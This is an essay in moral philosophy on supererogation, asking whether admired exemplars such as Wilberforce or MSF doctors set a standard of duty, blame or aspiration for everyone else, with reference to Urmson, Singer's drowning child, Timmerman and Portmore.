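# Moral exemplars and ordinary duty: should people like William Wilberforce or Médecins Sans Frontières doctors set the standard?

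## The question and its terms

A moral exemplar is a real person whose conduct many people admire as morally outstanding and hold up for others to learn from. William Wilberforce, a British member of Parliament, campaigned for some twenty years before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. A doctor who works for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), an international medical charity, may leave a safer and better-paid post to treat the wounded in a war or the sick in an epidemic. Most people who admire such conduct do less themselves. The question is whether they act wrongly or deserve blame for doing less, or whether they may admire the example without following it.

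Theologians have long debated this question, but its secular history is fairly short. Since 1958 moral philosophers have argued about it mainly under the heading of supererogation, which means going beyond the call of duty. Psychologists have also interviewed exemplary people and run experiments on how others respond to them.

### Exemplars, duties and acts beyond duty

An exemplar need not be famous. A woman who has spent ten years shopping and cooking for a cantankerous neighbour is an exemplar on her own street if parents there mention her when they teach their children how to treat people. Calling her an exemplar is a judgement about her and about how others use her example. It doesn't settle whether she had a duty to do what she did.

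A duty, or moral requirement, is something it is wrong not to do. In *Heroic Supererogation*, the philosopher Alfred Archer gives the examples of paying taxes and keeping promises, and identifies two features of such acts: other people can demand them, and can rightly blame a person who fails to do them. For example, someone who has promised to return a borrowed car by Friday has no grounds for complaint if the owner insists on it.

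A supererogatory act is morally optional and morally better than the least that duty allows. Driving a friend to the airport in the middle of the night is a small example, since the friend will be grateful for the lift but would have had no grievance without it. Archer explains that the act is compared with the other things the person could have done at that moment, so the label does not rank acts by importance. A minor favour can therefore go beyond duty even though saving a life can be a duty, especially when it requires no sacrifice from the rescuer.

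The airport example comes from David Heyd, who uses it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) to show that nobody has to offer the lift, but anyone who has promised it must turn up. A doctor's decision to volunteer abroad has much the same structure. She was probably free to stay at home, but once she has signed a contract and has patients in front of her, a good deal of what onlookers admire in her work may be duty. An admired life will usually contain both optional acts and duties, which is one reason to be careful when asking whether the life as a whole was required.

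Beyond this core, philosophers disagree about what else a supererogatory act needs. Heyd requires an intention to benefit someone else. Archer thinks any moral intention will do, and gives the example of Simon Wiesenthal, a Holocaust survivor who spent decades tracking down fugitive Nazis for the sake of justice, even though this led to physical attacks and made him constantly relive what had happened to him. The theologian B. J. Condrey (2020), in *The Possibility and Role of Supererogation in Protestant Ethics*, argues that a Christian account must also require a good motive. Archer describes a power-hungry candidate who rescues a drowning child to win votes. He counts the rescue as supererogatory because she intends the child's safety, but on Condrey's criterion her motive disqualifies it. Whoever is right, nobody would hold the candidate up for others to learn from, so an act beyond duty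 is not enough to make someone an exemplar.

### What an exemplar might set

"Set the standard" can mean several things when applied to people like Wilberforce. Suppose a hospital doctor in Leeds reads about a former colleague who now works for MSF, and stays where she is. If the colleague sets a standard of duty, the doctor acts wrongly by staying. If the colleague sets a standard of blame, other people may fairly blame the doctor for staying. If the colleague sets a standard of aspiration, the doctor might aim at a life like hers, in whole or in part, but wrongs nobody by falling short or aiming at something else. Even if the colleague sets no standard, her life is evidence of how much danger, separation and lost income at least one person has been able to bear.

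Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit us to answering yes to the others. A person who does wrong in ignorance or panic, for example, often has an excuse and so does not deserve blame. Heyd reports a stronger proposal from 2013, called "forced supererogation", that some acts are praiseworthy to do and plainly wrong to omit, although nobody deserves blame for omitting them. If there are such acts, a sound argument that the doctor in Leeds ought to go would still not entitle anyone to reproach her.

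The opposite case, in which someone deserves blame without breaching a duty, is more disputed. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, whose view Heyd also describes, point to things people morally expect of one another but do not regard as duties, such as thanking someone for a gift. On their account, a person who takes the gift and says nothing deserves blame but has breached no duty. Anyone who accepts Archer's two marks may suspect that the person did have a small duty of gratitude, and gratitude has traditionally counted as a duty. The dispute has limited bearing on exemplars because, as Heyd observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody morally expects heroic self-sacrifice. An account based on ordinary expectations therefore cannot by itself make a hero's conduct the standard for blaming others.

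Aspiration differs from both. Heyd contrasts duties, which are fairly definite and which everyone is supposed to be able to fulfil, with ideals, which have no upper limit. The principle that "ought" implies "can" limits duties, since it means a person has no duty to do what she cannot do, but it does not limit ideals in the same way. Someone can sensibly aim at perfect patience while knowing she will never reach it, and nobody could sensibly blame her for missing it. Aspiration can also be selective. A person might want Wilberforce's persistence for a local campaign about a dangerous road without wanting his life. There are also duties that few people would say they aspire to, such as paying tax on time.

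The evidential role of exemplars is the easiest to overrate. If someone argues that morality cannot require a doctor to spend years in dangerous places because nobody could stand it, a doctor who has stood it refutes that argument. But her example does not show that anyone else must do the same, since many things people can do are not duties, and she may be unusually resilient or have no children at home. Deriving a duty from her example requires a further premise. Archer mentions one candidate, the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell's view that people's duties depend partly on what they know. If that is right, learning about exemplars might change a person's duties, but the premise needs its own defence.

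### Where the idea of going beyond duty came from

The word "supererogation", which now means optional goodness, goes back to the story of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a man beaten by robbers. In the Latin text in Bible Study Tools' *Luke 10:35 In-Context*, the Samaritan gives an innkeeper two denarii for the man's care and promises to repay *quodcumque supererogaveris*, "whatever more you spend". Condrey, following Heyd, warns against reading a doctrine into the verb, which there means only spending extra money. He adds that the story ends with a command, "Go and do likewise". The story thus seems to present the Samaritan's conduct as a standard of duty.

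Theologians found better material in Matthew's Gospel, where a rich young man asks how to gain eternal life. Jesus tells him to keep the commandments, then adds that if he wants to be perfect he should sell what he has and give to the poor. Admiration for exemplars also seems to have helped the doctrine of supererogation develop. The North American Anglican's *Exposition of the Thirty Nine Articles Article XIV* traces it to the early Church's reverence for martyrs, whose intercession could release other people from church penalties. The early Christian writer Tertullian was already objecting to that practice, arguing that a martyr who was himself a sinner hardly had enough oil in his jar for two.

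Thomas Aquinas gave the doctrine its fullest statement in the thirteenth century. In the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent translation), he distinguishes a commandment, which obliges, from a counsel, which is "left to the option of the one to whom it is given". Commandments cover what people need for salvation, while counsels help them reach it more surely and quickly. The general counsels are poverty, chastity and obedience, the vows of monks and nuns, but a person can also follow a counsel on a single occasion, such as by giving alms when not obliged to. Aquinas places love of enemies partly in each category, since everyone must be ready to do good to an enemy in need, but actually doing so when there is no special need is a counsel.

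Aquinas also thought that an act can be optional in general but obligatory for some people. *Vocation to Love*, a study of Aquinas on supererogation, quotes him as holding that a man whom the Holy Spirit inspires to enter religious life has a duty to do so at once, without waiting for human advice. J. Hennessey notes in *Supererogation, Works of* that, for Aquinas, a person could also make a counsel binding on himself by vowing to follow it. According to Heyd, medieval Jewish thinkers disagreed about whether acts "beyond the line of the law" are binding. Nahmanides thought that such acts of piety and charity bound everyone, while Maimonides thought that they bound a pious few at most.

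The Catholic doctrine became controversial because the Church used it to raise money. Theologians reasoned that if Christ and the saints had done more than their own salvation required, their surplus merit formed a treasury that the Church could draw on for ordinary sinners. Pope Clement VI confirmed the teaching in 1343, according to *Supererogatory Works*, an Orthodox polemic against it. Believers could obtain an indulgence, a remission of penalties for sin, at first by joining a crusade and later by paying. Martin Luther made indulgences the subject of his ninety-five theses, which the church history on CCEL, an online library of Christian classics, dates to 31 October 1517.

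The Reformers attacked the theory along with the trade. In his *Institutes*, John Calvin starts from a saying of Jesus, that people who have done everything commanded should call themselves "unprofitable servants" who have only done their duty. He argues that nobody can go beyond the commandments, because God's law covers every act of worship and charity. To the objection that a servant may work harder than his master would have dared to ask, he replies that the servant's utmost ability already belongs to the master. Saint Paul had given up a right he could have claimed from the Corinthians, and Catholics saw this as a gift beyond duty. Calvin answers that Paul did it to protect the weak from false teachers, as a prudent minister was bound to do. The bishops and clergy of Wilberforce's own church, the Church of England, took the same side in 1562. Article XIV of their *Articles* declares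 that nobody can teach works of supererogation "without arrogancy and impiety".

Calvin combines two objections to supererogation. The first, which depends on the dispute over salvation, is that good works cannot earn merit with God, let alone merit that can be sold. Gregory Mellema, a philosopher whom Condrey follows, points out that a Protestant can accept this and still believe in supererogatory acts, because an act can be praiseworthy and optional without helping to justify anyone before God. The second objection is that duty already includes every good thing a person could do, and it applies even without the treasury of merit and indulgences. Calvin bases it on what servants owe a master who owns them. A secular version, known as anti-supererogationism, needs another reason to hold that the best available act is always required.

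After the Reformation the topic received little attention. John Stuart Mill complained in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865) that Comte, the French founder of positivism, left no room between duty and sin. *Mill on Worthiness* (2008) quotes his remedy, "an intermediate space, the region of positive worthiness", where altruism is praiseworthy but not owed. Sustained secular debate began only in 1958, when the British philosopher J. O. Urmson published "Saints and Heroes", arguing that the usual division of acts into required, forbidden and indifferent left out the best things people do. Thirty years later Urmson regretted bringing the theological word "supererogation" into philosophy. He still thought that saintly and heroic acts go beyond duty, but he disliked a blanket term that grouped them with considerateness and ordinary decency.

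### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence about exemplars bears equally on duty, blame and aspiration. Judgements about single cases show where thoughtful people draw the line of duty and can count against a theory that draws it elsewhere, although people who benefit from a low line may be poor judges of it. Ethical theory has to supply the reasons for any line, including the claim that everyone must live like an MSF doctor. Exemplars' own accounts of how they saw their choice are some evidence about duty and better evidence about motivation. Studies of exemplary people, together with the historical and institutional record, can establish what particular people gave up, how they fared and what their sacrifice achieved. Experiments measure whether hearing about an exemplar moves people to act or puts them off, so they bear mainly on aspiration and on whether holding up an example does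 any good. Everyday conduct shows what people expect of their peers and themselves. It can explain why someone who does as much as her neighbours is rarely blamed, but it doesn't settle whether they all ought to do more.

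## What judgements about single cases show

Urmson built his 1958 argument on imaginary cases. In one, a soldier drops a live hand grenade during practice, and another soldier throws himself on it and dies, shielding the rest of the squad with his body. In another, a doctor volunteers to treat the sick in a city full of plague. In Urmson's terms, the soldier is a hero because fear would stop most people from doing what he did, and the doctor is a saint because self-interest would stop most people from volunteering. Someone who joins MSF during an epidemic makes a choice close to the doctor's. One real counterpart to the soldier is Adel Termos, whose case opens Archer's *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty*. Termos had just witnessed a bombing outside a mosque in Beirut when he noticed a second bomber heading for a crowd. He tackled the man and died in the explosion, but the crowd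 survived.

### Why Urmson wanted a fourth category

The soldier's act does not fit well into the usual division of acts into required, permitted and forbidden. It is clearly not forbidden, and Urmson argued that it isn't required either, since nobody could reasonably have demanded it of him or blamed him for staying where he was. That makes it permitted, but so is choosing mint ice cream over vanilla, and the label leaves out that the soldier did something extraordinarily good. So Urmson wanted a further category, which later philosophers described as acts that are good to do but not bad to omit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this description covers small favours and politeness as well as the acts of saints and heroes.

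Some heroic acts are duties. Archer recalls another of Urmson's examples, a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city when most doctors would run away. He is only doing his duty, but people admire him because so few would manage it in his position. Admiration for an act therefore doesn't prove that the act was optional.

Urmson also had to explain why duty should stop short of the best that people can do. He thought of duty as the minimum that people need from one another in order to live together, and he gave several reasons for keeping it there:

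- Some conduct, such as killing and stealing, would make life together intolerable, so moral pressure should be greatest where everyone's compliance matters most.
- Ordinary people must be able to do their duty. If the moral code asks for far more than they can manage, they may stop complying with the rest of it.
- Duties have to fit into rules that people can state and learn. "Keep your promises" is such a rule, but it is hard to write one that picks out who should go to the plague city.
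- People can exact a duty from one another like a debt. The squad could insist that their comrade handle grenades carefully, but not that he die for them.
- The higher acts are gracious. They come from a positive ideal, and they would lose some of their value if people did them under pressure.

Most of these reasons concern what people gain by limiting the demands they make on one another. They are good reasons not to reproach doctors who stay at home. It is less clear that a doctor wondering whether to go can conclude from them that she has no duty to.

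### Does praising a saint commit us to anything?

Some philosophers thought Urmson had given up on the threefold division too quickly. An early reply, *Professor Urmson on 'saints and Heroes'*, argued that he had stated it in an unnecessarily implausible form. Elizabeth Pybus offered a more ambitious defence in *Saints and Heroes*, a 1982 article with the same title as Urmson's, which tried to use his own evidence against him.

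Urmson's case for a fourth category depends on our giving the soldier and the doctor moral praise. Pybus argued that to praise someone morally is to say that people ought to be like that, and that anyone who says so sincerely has to try to live up to it. On this view, someone who thinks self-sacrifice is the supreme moral ideal, but sees no reason why anyone, herself included, should pursue it, is either confused or admires it in some non-moral way, as she might admire a painting. Pybus did not think this gave anyone a licence to preach. Most people believe that honesty is required without demanding it of their neighbours.

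Pybus denied that this requires everyone who admires the plague doctor to go to the plague city. If the whole squad jumped on the grenade, there would be nobody left to save, and if every doctor went to the plague city, patients everywhere else would suffer. She argued that praising an act commits us to the virtue behind it, and that the same virtue leads different people to do different things. An agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may be just as brave as the soldier. On this view, the doctor in Leeds who admires her former colleague need not join MSF, but she must show equivalent courage in her own life. Pybus held that everyone should be "as brave as it is humanly possible for us to be" and should perform acts of the same order as those Urmson placed beyond duty.

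Patricia McGoldrick defended supererogation in 1984. As Archer reports in *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty*, she held that supererogatory acts are distinguished by sacrifice or the risk of it, and that the size of the sacrifice stops them from being duties. If she is right, someone can praise the soldier wholeheartedly, and want some of his courage, without thinking that anyone owed the squad his life. Commenting on the exchange in *Obligation, Supererogation and Self-sacrifice* (1987), Russell Jacobs described the disagreement as being about whether an act can stop being required solely because the sacrifice is too great.

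Pybus's original article argues against letting fear excuse people from being brave. An inclination to favouritism does not excuse anyone from being just, and selfishness does not excuse anyone from helping others, so it is hard to see why fear should be different. This argument is persuasive about difficulty but much less so about loss. A timid soldier would find it harder than a fearless one to fall on the grenade, but both would die. Archer mentions a variation on the case that also favours McGoldrick. If the soldier could save his comrades without any risk to himself, he would plausibly have to do so. The number of lives he could save is the same in both versions, so what the soldier would lose seems to change the verdict.

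In *A Plea for the Supererogatory* (1986), her reply to McGoldrick, Pybus denied that she was treating virtues as techniques, separate from the ends that virtuous people pursue. To be benevolent, she wrote, a person must at least sometimes aim at the good of others. This rules out admiring the plague doctor's courage as a mere skill, like good balance. But a person could meet this condition by often helping others, making moderate sacrifices, without ever risking her life.

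P. F. Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* gives another reason to doubt that praise commits us to so much. No single life could realise every ideal that attracts a person, and Strawson thought someone could consistently hold to one ideal while strongly wanting other people to live by incompatible ones. For example, someone who has stayed at home to care for a disabled brother may be very glad that war surgeons exist. Pybus thought Strawson was making a different sort of point, and she could say that the carer and the surgeon share the same devotion to others. But if devotion is the common standard, it doesn't follow that everyone must accept the surgeon's risks. Pybus is right that moral admiration is somewhat hollow if it makes no difference to how the admirer lives. That is a good argument for treating exemplars as a standard to aspire to, but it doesn't establish a duty to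 make sacrifices as large as theirs.

### Singer's drowning child

Urmson's cases suggest that most people do nothing wrong when they leave the largest sacrifices to others. The philosopher Peter Singer used a case involving a much smaller sacrifice to argue that they should not have a clear conscience about how they use their money. He wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and aid by then totalled about £65 million.

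The essay appears in full in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, a page from an organisation whose members pledge a tenth of their income to good causes. Its argument runs as follows:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
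3. By giving to relief funds, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Singer illustrated the second premise with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who wades in will get muddy clothes, but obviously ought to do it anyway.

Singer also offered a weaker version of the premise, which covers only very bad things that we can prevent without sacrificing anything morally significant. The stronger version requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them not much better off than the refugees. The weaker one may let them stop sooner, but buying new clothes to look well dressed while other people starve would still be wrong under it. Singer thought the stronger version was correct and included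 the weaker one because he believed hardly anyone could deny it. In a later postscript, which Giving What We Can also reproduces, he accepted that the weaker version was too weak. The philosopher John Arthur had pointed out that a person could avoid its demands by insisting, without obvious irrationality, that being fashionably dressed is morally significant.

Singer disagrees with Urmson less than he seems to. He said he was not denying that some acts are good to do but not wrong to omit. He argued that giving to famine relief is not one of them. Even his stronger principle arguably doesn't require Urmson's soldier to sacrifice himself, because the soldier's own life is comparable in importance to any one of the lives he would save. Someone who adds those lives together may disagree.

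A few people reject the verdict about the pond itself. In an exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan questions whether anyone is obliged to rescue the child, partly because we would praise the rescuer as a hero. He also notes that Anglo-American law has for centuries recognised no enforceable obligation to help strangers. Matt Zwolinski replies that somebody who walked past without a very good excuse would be acting quite wrongly. Zwolinski has the stronger argument. Urmson's doctor who stays at his post is a hero and is also doing his duty, so our praise for the rescuer does little to show that the rescue is optional. The legal point is also weak, because many wrongs are legal.

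### Why the pond and the relief fund seem different

People judge the pond and the grenade differently because one rescuer only dirties some clothes, while the other dies. But a donation may be no greater a sacrifice than dirtying the clothes, and most people still regard it as optional. If they are right, there must be some other morally important difference between the child in the pond and a refugee thousands of miles away.

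One candidate is distance. Singer accepted that people are more likely to help someone close by, and that they once had a good reason to start there, because they could see what their neighbours needed. By 1971, however, relief workers on the spot could direct money to a refugee almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on her own street. Travis Timmerman's 2015 article *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* rejects Singer's conclusion but grants that distance has no moral importance in itself. Timmerman adds that some people mistake a psychological difference for a moral one, because seeing a child suffer moves them more than thinking about suffering in the abstract. He cites the philosopher F. M. Kamm as someone who disagrees about distance. But if distance mattered only because it dulls sympathy, it would explain why people neglect refugees without excusing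 the neglect.

Another candidate is the number of people who could help. Singer asked his readers to picture other adults standing around the pond doing nothing, and he thought it absurd that their presence would weaken the passer-by's duty. He then considered the subtler argument that if everyone in a similar position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. Singer replied that this would be true if everyone else did give £5, but they don't. Other people's gifts can reduce what a donor owes because they reduce the need that is left, but the fact that millions of others could have given does not. Timmerman grants this as well, and it seems right at least where lives are at stake and each rescuer would have to give up little.

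Timmerman's own explanation is that people imagine the pond as a once-in-a-lifetime emergency, whereas a person with spare income can always save another life by giving again. He makes the two situations alike with a story about "Unlucky Lisa". Hackers will keep taking $200 from Lisa's account every five minutes until she gets to her bank in person. On the way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a small child drowning in it. Pulling out a child takes about five minutes, so each rescue costs her about $200, and once she goes into the bank the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

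If Singer's second premise is true, Lisa has to keep rescuing children until she has little left beyond what she needs for a healthy life, and she can never rebuild her savings. Timmerman thinks it more plausible that at least once in, say, her remaining eighty years, she is permitted to stop the hackers early enough to pay for an evening at the theatre. That evening is not nearly as important as a child's life, so if Lisa may go even once, the premise is false. The weaker version of the premise might survive, since a lifetime without any such pleasure is arguably a morally significant loss even if one missed evening is not.

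A defender of Singer could reply that on the night Lisa goes to the theatre, a child drowns whom she could have reached in five minutes. We would condemn a stranger who walked past that child to see a play, and the child's need is no smaller because Lisa has already saved hundreds of others. Singer conceded in his essay that people would be reluctant to accept how much his view required, but he took this as a criticism of ordinary standards rather than of the view. *Save the children!* (Logins 2016), another reply to Timmerman, calls the common-sense intuitions behind the case "putative", which is fair because Timmerman says only that he suspects most people will share his verdict.

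How much Lisa's case damages Singer's argument depends on why he used the pond. If he meant to show that everyone who would wade in already accepts his principle, Timmerman has a good answer, since a person can believe that she must save one child at a cost of $200 without believing that she must do it all day, every day, until she dies. Singer also cannot dismiss judgements about Lisa as unreliable while relying on judgements about the pond. But he presents the pond as an application of the principle, and Timmerman acknowledges in a note that Singer probably accepts the principle because it seems plausible in itself. A reader can therefore keep the principle if she is more confident in it than in the judgement that Lisa is entitled to a night out.

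Repetition seems the best of these explanations. It also fits McGoldrick's view of heroes, because a sacrifice that is trivial once can add up to most of what a person has when repeated. But it does little to excuse people who give nothing. Timmerman is inclined to think that Lisa must rescue a great many children, though far fewer than Singer's principle implies, and that people in rich countries should give as much as she would have to give up.

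The pond case also differs in that the child needs someone to wade in, whereas people can help the distant poor in many ways. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, argues that this makes Singer's inference invalid, because even if we must prevent some suffering, it does not follow that we must do it by donating. A person might volunteer, or campaign for better economic policies. Luczak thinks the inference would work if we also had a duty to help in the most effective way, but he rejects that duty because it would force people to abandon commitments that make them who they are. His logical point is sound, but it excuses people from less than he suggests. Someone who has campaigned all week and still has money for clothes she doesn't need can prevent more deaths by donating it, so Singer's principle applies to her again. Luczak's argument does count against treating any one kind of exemplar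 as compulsory. If the duty is to help, a person might fulfil it through political work like Wilberforce's, or in some quieter way, rather than by working in a war zone as some Médecins Sans Frontières doctors do.

### How far to trust these judgements

Singer did not think that ordinary judgements about giving were evidence against him. He suggested that Urmson had explained them without justifying them. A society needs its members to refrain from killing and stealing, but it can survive if they ignore foreigners, which would explain why people learn to call refraining from killing and stealing a duty and helping foreigners charity. This explanation fits the soldier's case less easily, because his comrades belong to his own society and need him badly, yet even they could not demand that he die for them.

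Urmson worried that a stricter moral code would lead people to give up on morality altogether. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, which imaginary cases can't test. Singer thought a general breakdown unlikely, and argued that what people find possible depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. If a rich man who gives away 5 percent of his income is considered most generous, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. The same proposal might sound stingy in a society that held that nobody should have more than enough while others go short. Singer also said that Urmson's worry applies to what we should require of other people, not to what we ourselves ought to do.

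The weight we should give a judgement about a case also depends on what we want from moral theory. Annas (2015), in *Virtue and Heroism*, says that a theory should make sense of our lives and of the people we admire, so a theory that explains heroes poorly is defective. She recognises that other philosophers begin with different concerns. People who worry that their sense of duty merely reflects the prejudices of those who raised them will want a theory that can correct their judgements, and will be less troubled when it conflicts with them. We cannot settle which of these attitudes is right by pointing to agreement about a case.

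Cases are most useful when the verdict is firm and only one thing changes between them, as when Archer removes the risk from the soldier's rescue. They are less useful when little is at stake. Archer describes a shopper who gets a free second copy of a book and gives it to a friend, and he concedes that it is hard to have clear intuitions about whether such a trivial kindness is optional. Cases are also a poor guide to how much duty requires. Timmerman declines to say how many children Lisa must save, and the judgement that she may go to the theatre once is consistent with a duty to give away almost everything.

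None of these stories matches the choice facing the doctor in Leeds. Joining MSF would be a greater sacrifice than muddying her clothes, though probably not a fatal one, and it would take months rather than a few minutes. Another doctor might go in her place, and she would be leaving patients in Leeds who also need her.

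## How a better act can be optional

Suppose a year of relief work is morally the best thing the doctor in Leeds could do, even allowing for the patients she would leave behind. Most people would still say she may stay at home, but it is hard to explain why. *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It* (Dorsey, 2013) quotes the philosopher James Dreier on the difficulty. When an act is supererogatory, the moral reasons for it outweigh any against it, because otherwise it would not be the better act. Dreier could not see in what sense morality then permits anyone to refrain.

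Philosophers call this the paradox of supererogation. Archer, in *The Supererogatory and How Not to Accommodate It*, presents it as a clash between the belief that supererogatory acts are possible and the good-ought tie-up, the principle that if an act is obligatory, no other available act is morally better. On this principle, a person who does her duty has done the best she could, so no better act is left to count as supererogatory.

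One answer is that duty requires only an act that is good enough. Dorsey objects that this gives the wrong result when helping requires no sacrifice. If staying put is good enough for Urmson's soldier when covering the grenade would kill him, it should also be good enough when he could save everyone without risk. Yet in that case he would clearly have to save them. A satisfactory answer must therefore depend on something besides how much good each act does.

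### Requiring the best

Anti-supererogationists accept the tie-up and conclude that no act goes beyond duty. Susan Hale argued for this from saints' own judgement that they had only done what they ought. Fritts and Miller (2020), in *Must we be perfect?*, argue from moral theory, noting first that none of the main theories has a natural place for supererogation. Standard utilitarianism requires whatever has the best results. On Kant's theory, an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, so it is hard to see how an act beyond duty could have more worth than a dutiful one.

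Virtue ethics looks more promising, but Fritts and Miller cite a 2013 article in which Roger Crisp finds no room for supererogation in Aristotle. On Crisp's reading, an act either hits the target of virtue or misses it, and all the acts that hit it are equally virtuous. Rebecca Stangl replied that some virtuous acts are plainly more virtuous than others. Fritts and Miller agree with her, but ask why the target should include anything less than the most virtuous act. Their question is fair, but it has an answer if the sacrifice an act involves can affect what virtue requires.

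Fritts and Miller's main positive argument is that their view is simpler. On their account, "ought" always means the same thing, and obligation is the top of a single scale of moral reasons. Believers in supererogation have to draw a line partway up the scale and explain why it falls there. Fritts and Miller think the main support for such a line is intuition, which they distrust because people tend to overrate their own goodness and measure themselves against their neighbours. This is a good reason to be suspicious when comfortable people say they have given enough to charity, but a weaker reason to doubt the verdict about the soldier, since few of the people who excuse him expect ever to face a grenade.

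Their view is less harsh than it sounds. It allows several acts to tie for best, and it doesn't assume that the best act is the one with the best consequences, so an hour spent tutoring a struggling pupil need not be worse than an hour spent earning £10 for a malaria charity. It also separates wrongdoing from blame. The doctor who stays in Leeds acts wrongly if going would be better, but she may have an excuse, such as that she didn't know this, that she was unable to go, or that going would have been extremely demanding.

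The last of these excuses, the size of the sacrifice, is harder to explain. Ignorance and panic explain why someone did something wrong. A soldier who understands the situation, stays calm and decides that he wants to live has no excuse of that kind. If the size of the sacrifice is enough to excuse him, Fritts and Miller agree with their opponents that it matters, and disagree only about whether it removes the duty or the blame. Their account of duty is simpler, but they still need to explain which sacrifices excuse people and why.

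### Personal reasons for declining

Douglas Portmore holds that the sacrifice an act requires helps determine whether it is a duty at all. He explains in his *Précis* of *Commonsense Consequentialism* that he used to be a utilitarian but could not reconcile utilitarianism with the view that people always have decisive reason, all things considered, to do their duty. Utilitarianism requires some sacrifices that seem unreasonable. If duty can never require an unreasonable sacrifice, a person's non-moral reasons, including her concern for her own life, must help determine what her duty is.

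In *Dual-ranking act-consequentialism*, he therefore defends a theory that ranks acts twice, once by moral reasons alone and once by all reasons together. An act is wrong if some alternative ranks higher both times. Suppose the doctor has three options, each with an invented number for the moral reason in its favour and another for the sacrifice it requires of her. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the reason overall.

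| Option | Moral reason | Cost to her | Reason overall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Give a tenth of her income | 10 | 3 | 7 | Permitted |
| Leave for a year of relief work | 40 | 60 | −20 | Supererogatory |

Doing nothing is wrong because giving a tenth scores higher on both moral reasons (10 to 0) and reasons overall (7 to 0). Relief work scores higher than giving on moral reasons but not on reasons overall, so giving is permitted. Relief work is also permitted, because nothing scores higher on moral reasons, and it is supererogatory because it is morally better than giving. If relief work required a sacrifice of less than 33 from her, it would score more than 7 overall, and giving a tenth would become wrong.

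This solves the paradox by rejecting the tie-up, but it implies that the doctor who goes makes a mistake, all things considered, and it would be strange to hold her up as an example. Her reasons come to −20 for going and 7 for staying and giving, so she acts against their balance when she goes. Changing the numbers would not help much. If a morally better act also had more reason overall in its favour, Portmore's rule would make the lesser act wrong, and the better one would no longer be optional. A hero's optional act can therefore have, at best, as much overall reason in its favour as the ordinary alternative.

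One possible reply uses Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's requiring strength, its power to make an act required, and its justifying strength, its power to make an act permissible despite the reasons against it. Sparing strangers a serious harm can justify accepting a comparable harm oneself, but refusing would not be irrational. The doctor's reason to treat the wounded might have a requiring strength of 40 and a justifying strength of 80. If the reasons against going have a strength of 60, her reason to treat the wounded is too weak to require her to go but strong enough to make going reasonable. The figure of −20 came from assuming that each reason has only one strength. On Gert's view, some sacrifices can still be foolish, such as giving up the same year to cure a few headaches.

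*Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* proposes a similar solution using prerogatives, which are permissions that carry weight but do not count in favour of anything. On this view the doctor has most reason to go, but her prerogative not to harm herself permits her to do less. This seems to describe heroes better than Portmore's original rule, on which they do what they have most reason to do only when there is a tie.

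Dorsey thinks that any view of this kind permits too much. He imagines Gus, who inherits enough money either to save ten lives through Oxfam or to buy a car that would let him see far more of his partner. Most people would say that Gus may buy the car. Stan wants the same car for the same reason, but can get the money only by beating up Jerry, who has just inherited money. Dorsey assumes that beating someone up to save ten lives would be permissible, so the moral reason against the beating is no stronger than the moral reason to save the ten. Since wanting the car justifies Gus in letting ten people die, it should also justify Stan in beating up Jerry, which is absurd.

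The best reply is that a permission to favour oneself does not have the same weight in every conflict. *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* takes this point from Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert. If it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two people, it is just as wrong when the killer is one of the two saved. A person may put her own interests ahead of a chance to do more good, but not ahead of someone else's rights. This resolves Stan's case, but it also means that a table like the doctor's, which gives each option one fixed level of personal sacrifice, cannot represent every choice.

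Dorsey keeps the tie-up and reinterprets supererogation. He describes Rose, a comfortable retiree who spends much of her money and time supporting a struggling family. On his view, morality may require her to help, but her help is still supererogatory because she isn't required to give it all things considered. Archer replies that this gives up the reason for having the category. Urmson wanted to explain why nobody could demand that the soldier cover the grenade, or blame him for not doing so. A person might be required, all things considered, to eat a healthy diet, but it doesn't follow that others can demand it of her.

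### What other people may demand

Some philosophers define duty as what people may demand of one another. Archer cites Mill, who thought a person may rightfully be compelled to do her duty, and Stephen Darwall, who connects obligation with what members of the moral community can demand. If they are right, the soldier has no duty to cover the grenade, however good the act would be, because nobody could legitimately demand it of him.

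This lets us say that someone ought to do a thing without having an obligation to do it. Portmore, in *Morality and Practical Reasons*, gives the example of a man who ought to send his mother flowers for Mother's Day but must at least send a card. He has most reason to send flowers, because they would mean a lot to her and cause him little trouble. But she has a right to demand only the card, and he would deserve blame only if he sent neither. *Heroes and Jerks* (2026) extends this to larger sacrifices, arguing that sometimes a person should, for moral reasons, be a hero even though morality does not require it. A friend could therefore correctly tell the doctor in Leeds that she should go, without implying that she would do wrong by staying.

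Fritts and Miller object that some duties cannot be enforced. The state can make a father pay child support, but it can't make him fulfil his duty to be a father to his children. This is a good objection to defining duty by what people may be compelled to do. It is a weaker objection to defining it by what others can reasonably demand, since a neglected child can reasonably demand her father's attention even if no court can secure it.

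A more serious worry is that the account doesn't go far enough. Patients in a war zone desperately need a surgeon, and the account must explain why they may not demand that the doctor come. If the answer is only that she has no duty to come, the account is circular. Darwall (2017) sharpens the question by proposing that moral reasons are facts that tend to make an act obligatory. The patients' need would then tend to make it obligatory for her to go, so if going is optional, something must counteract that tendency. Most plausibly, it is what she would lose by going. The appeal to demands therefore adds to Portmore's and Gert's accounts more than it competes with them. It explains why duty and blame go together, while what the agent would lose helps to explain which good acts are duties and which are optional.

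### Better and worse without a line

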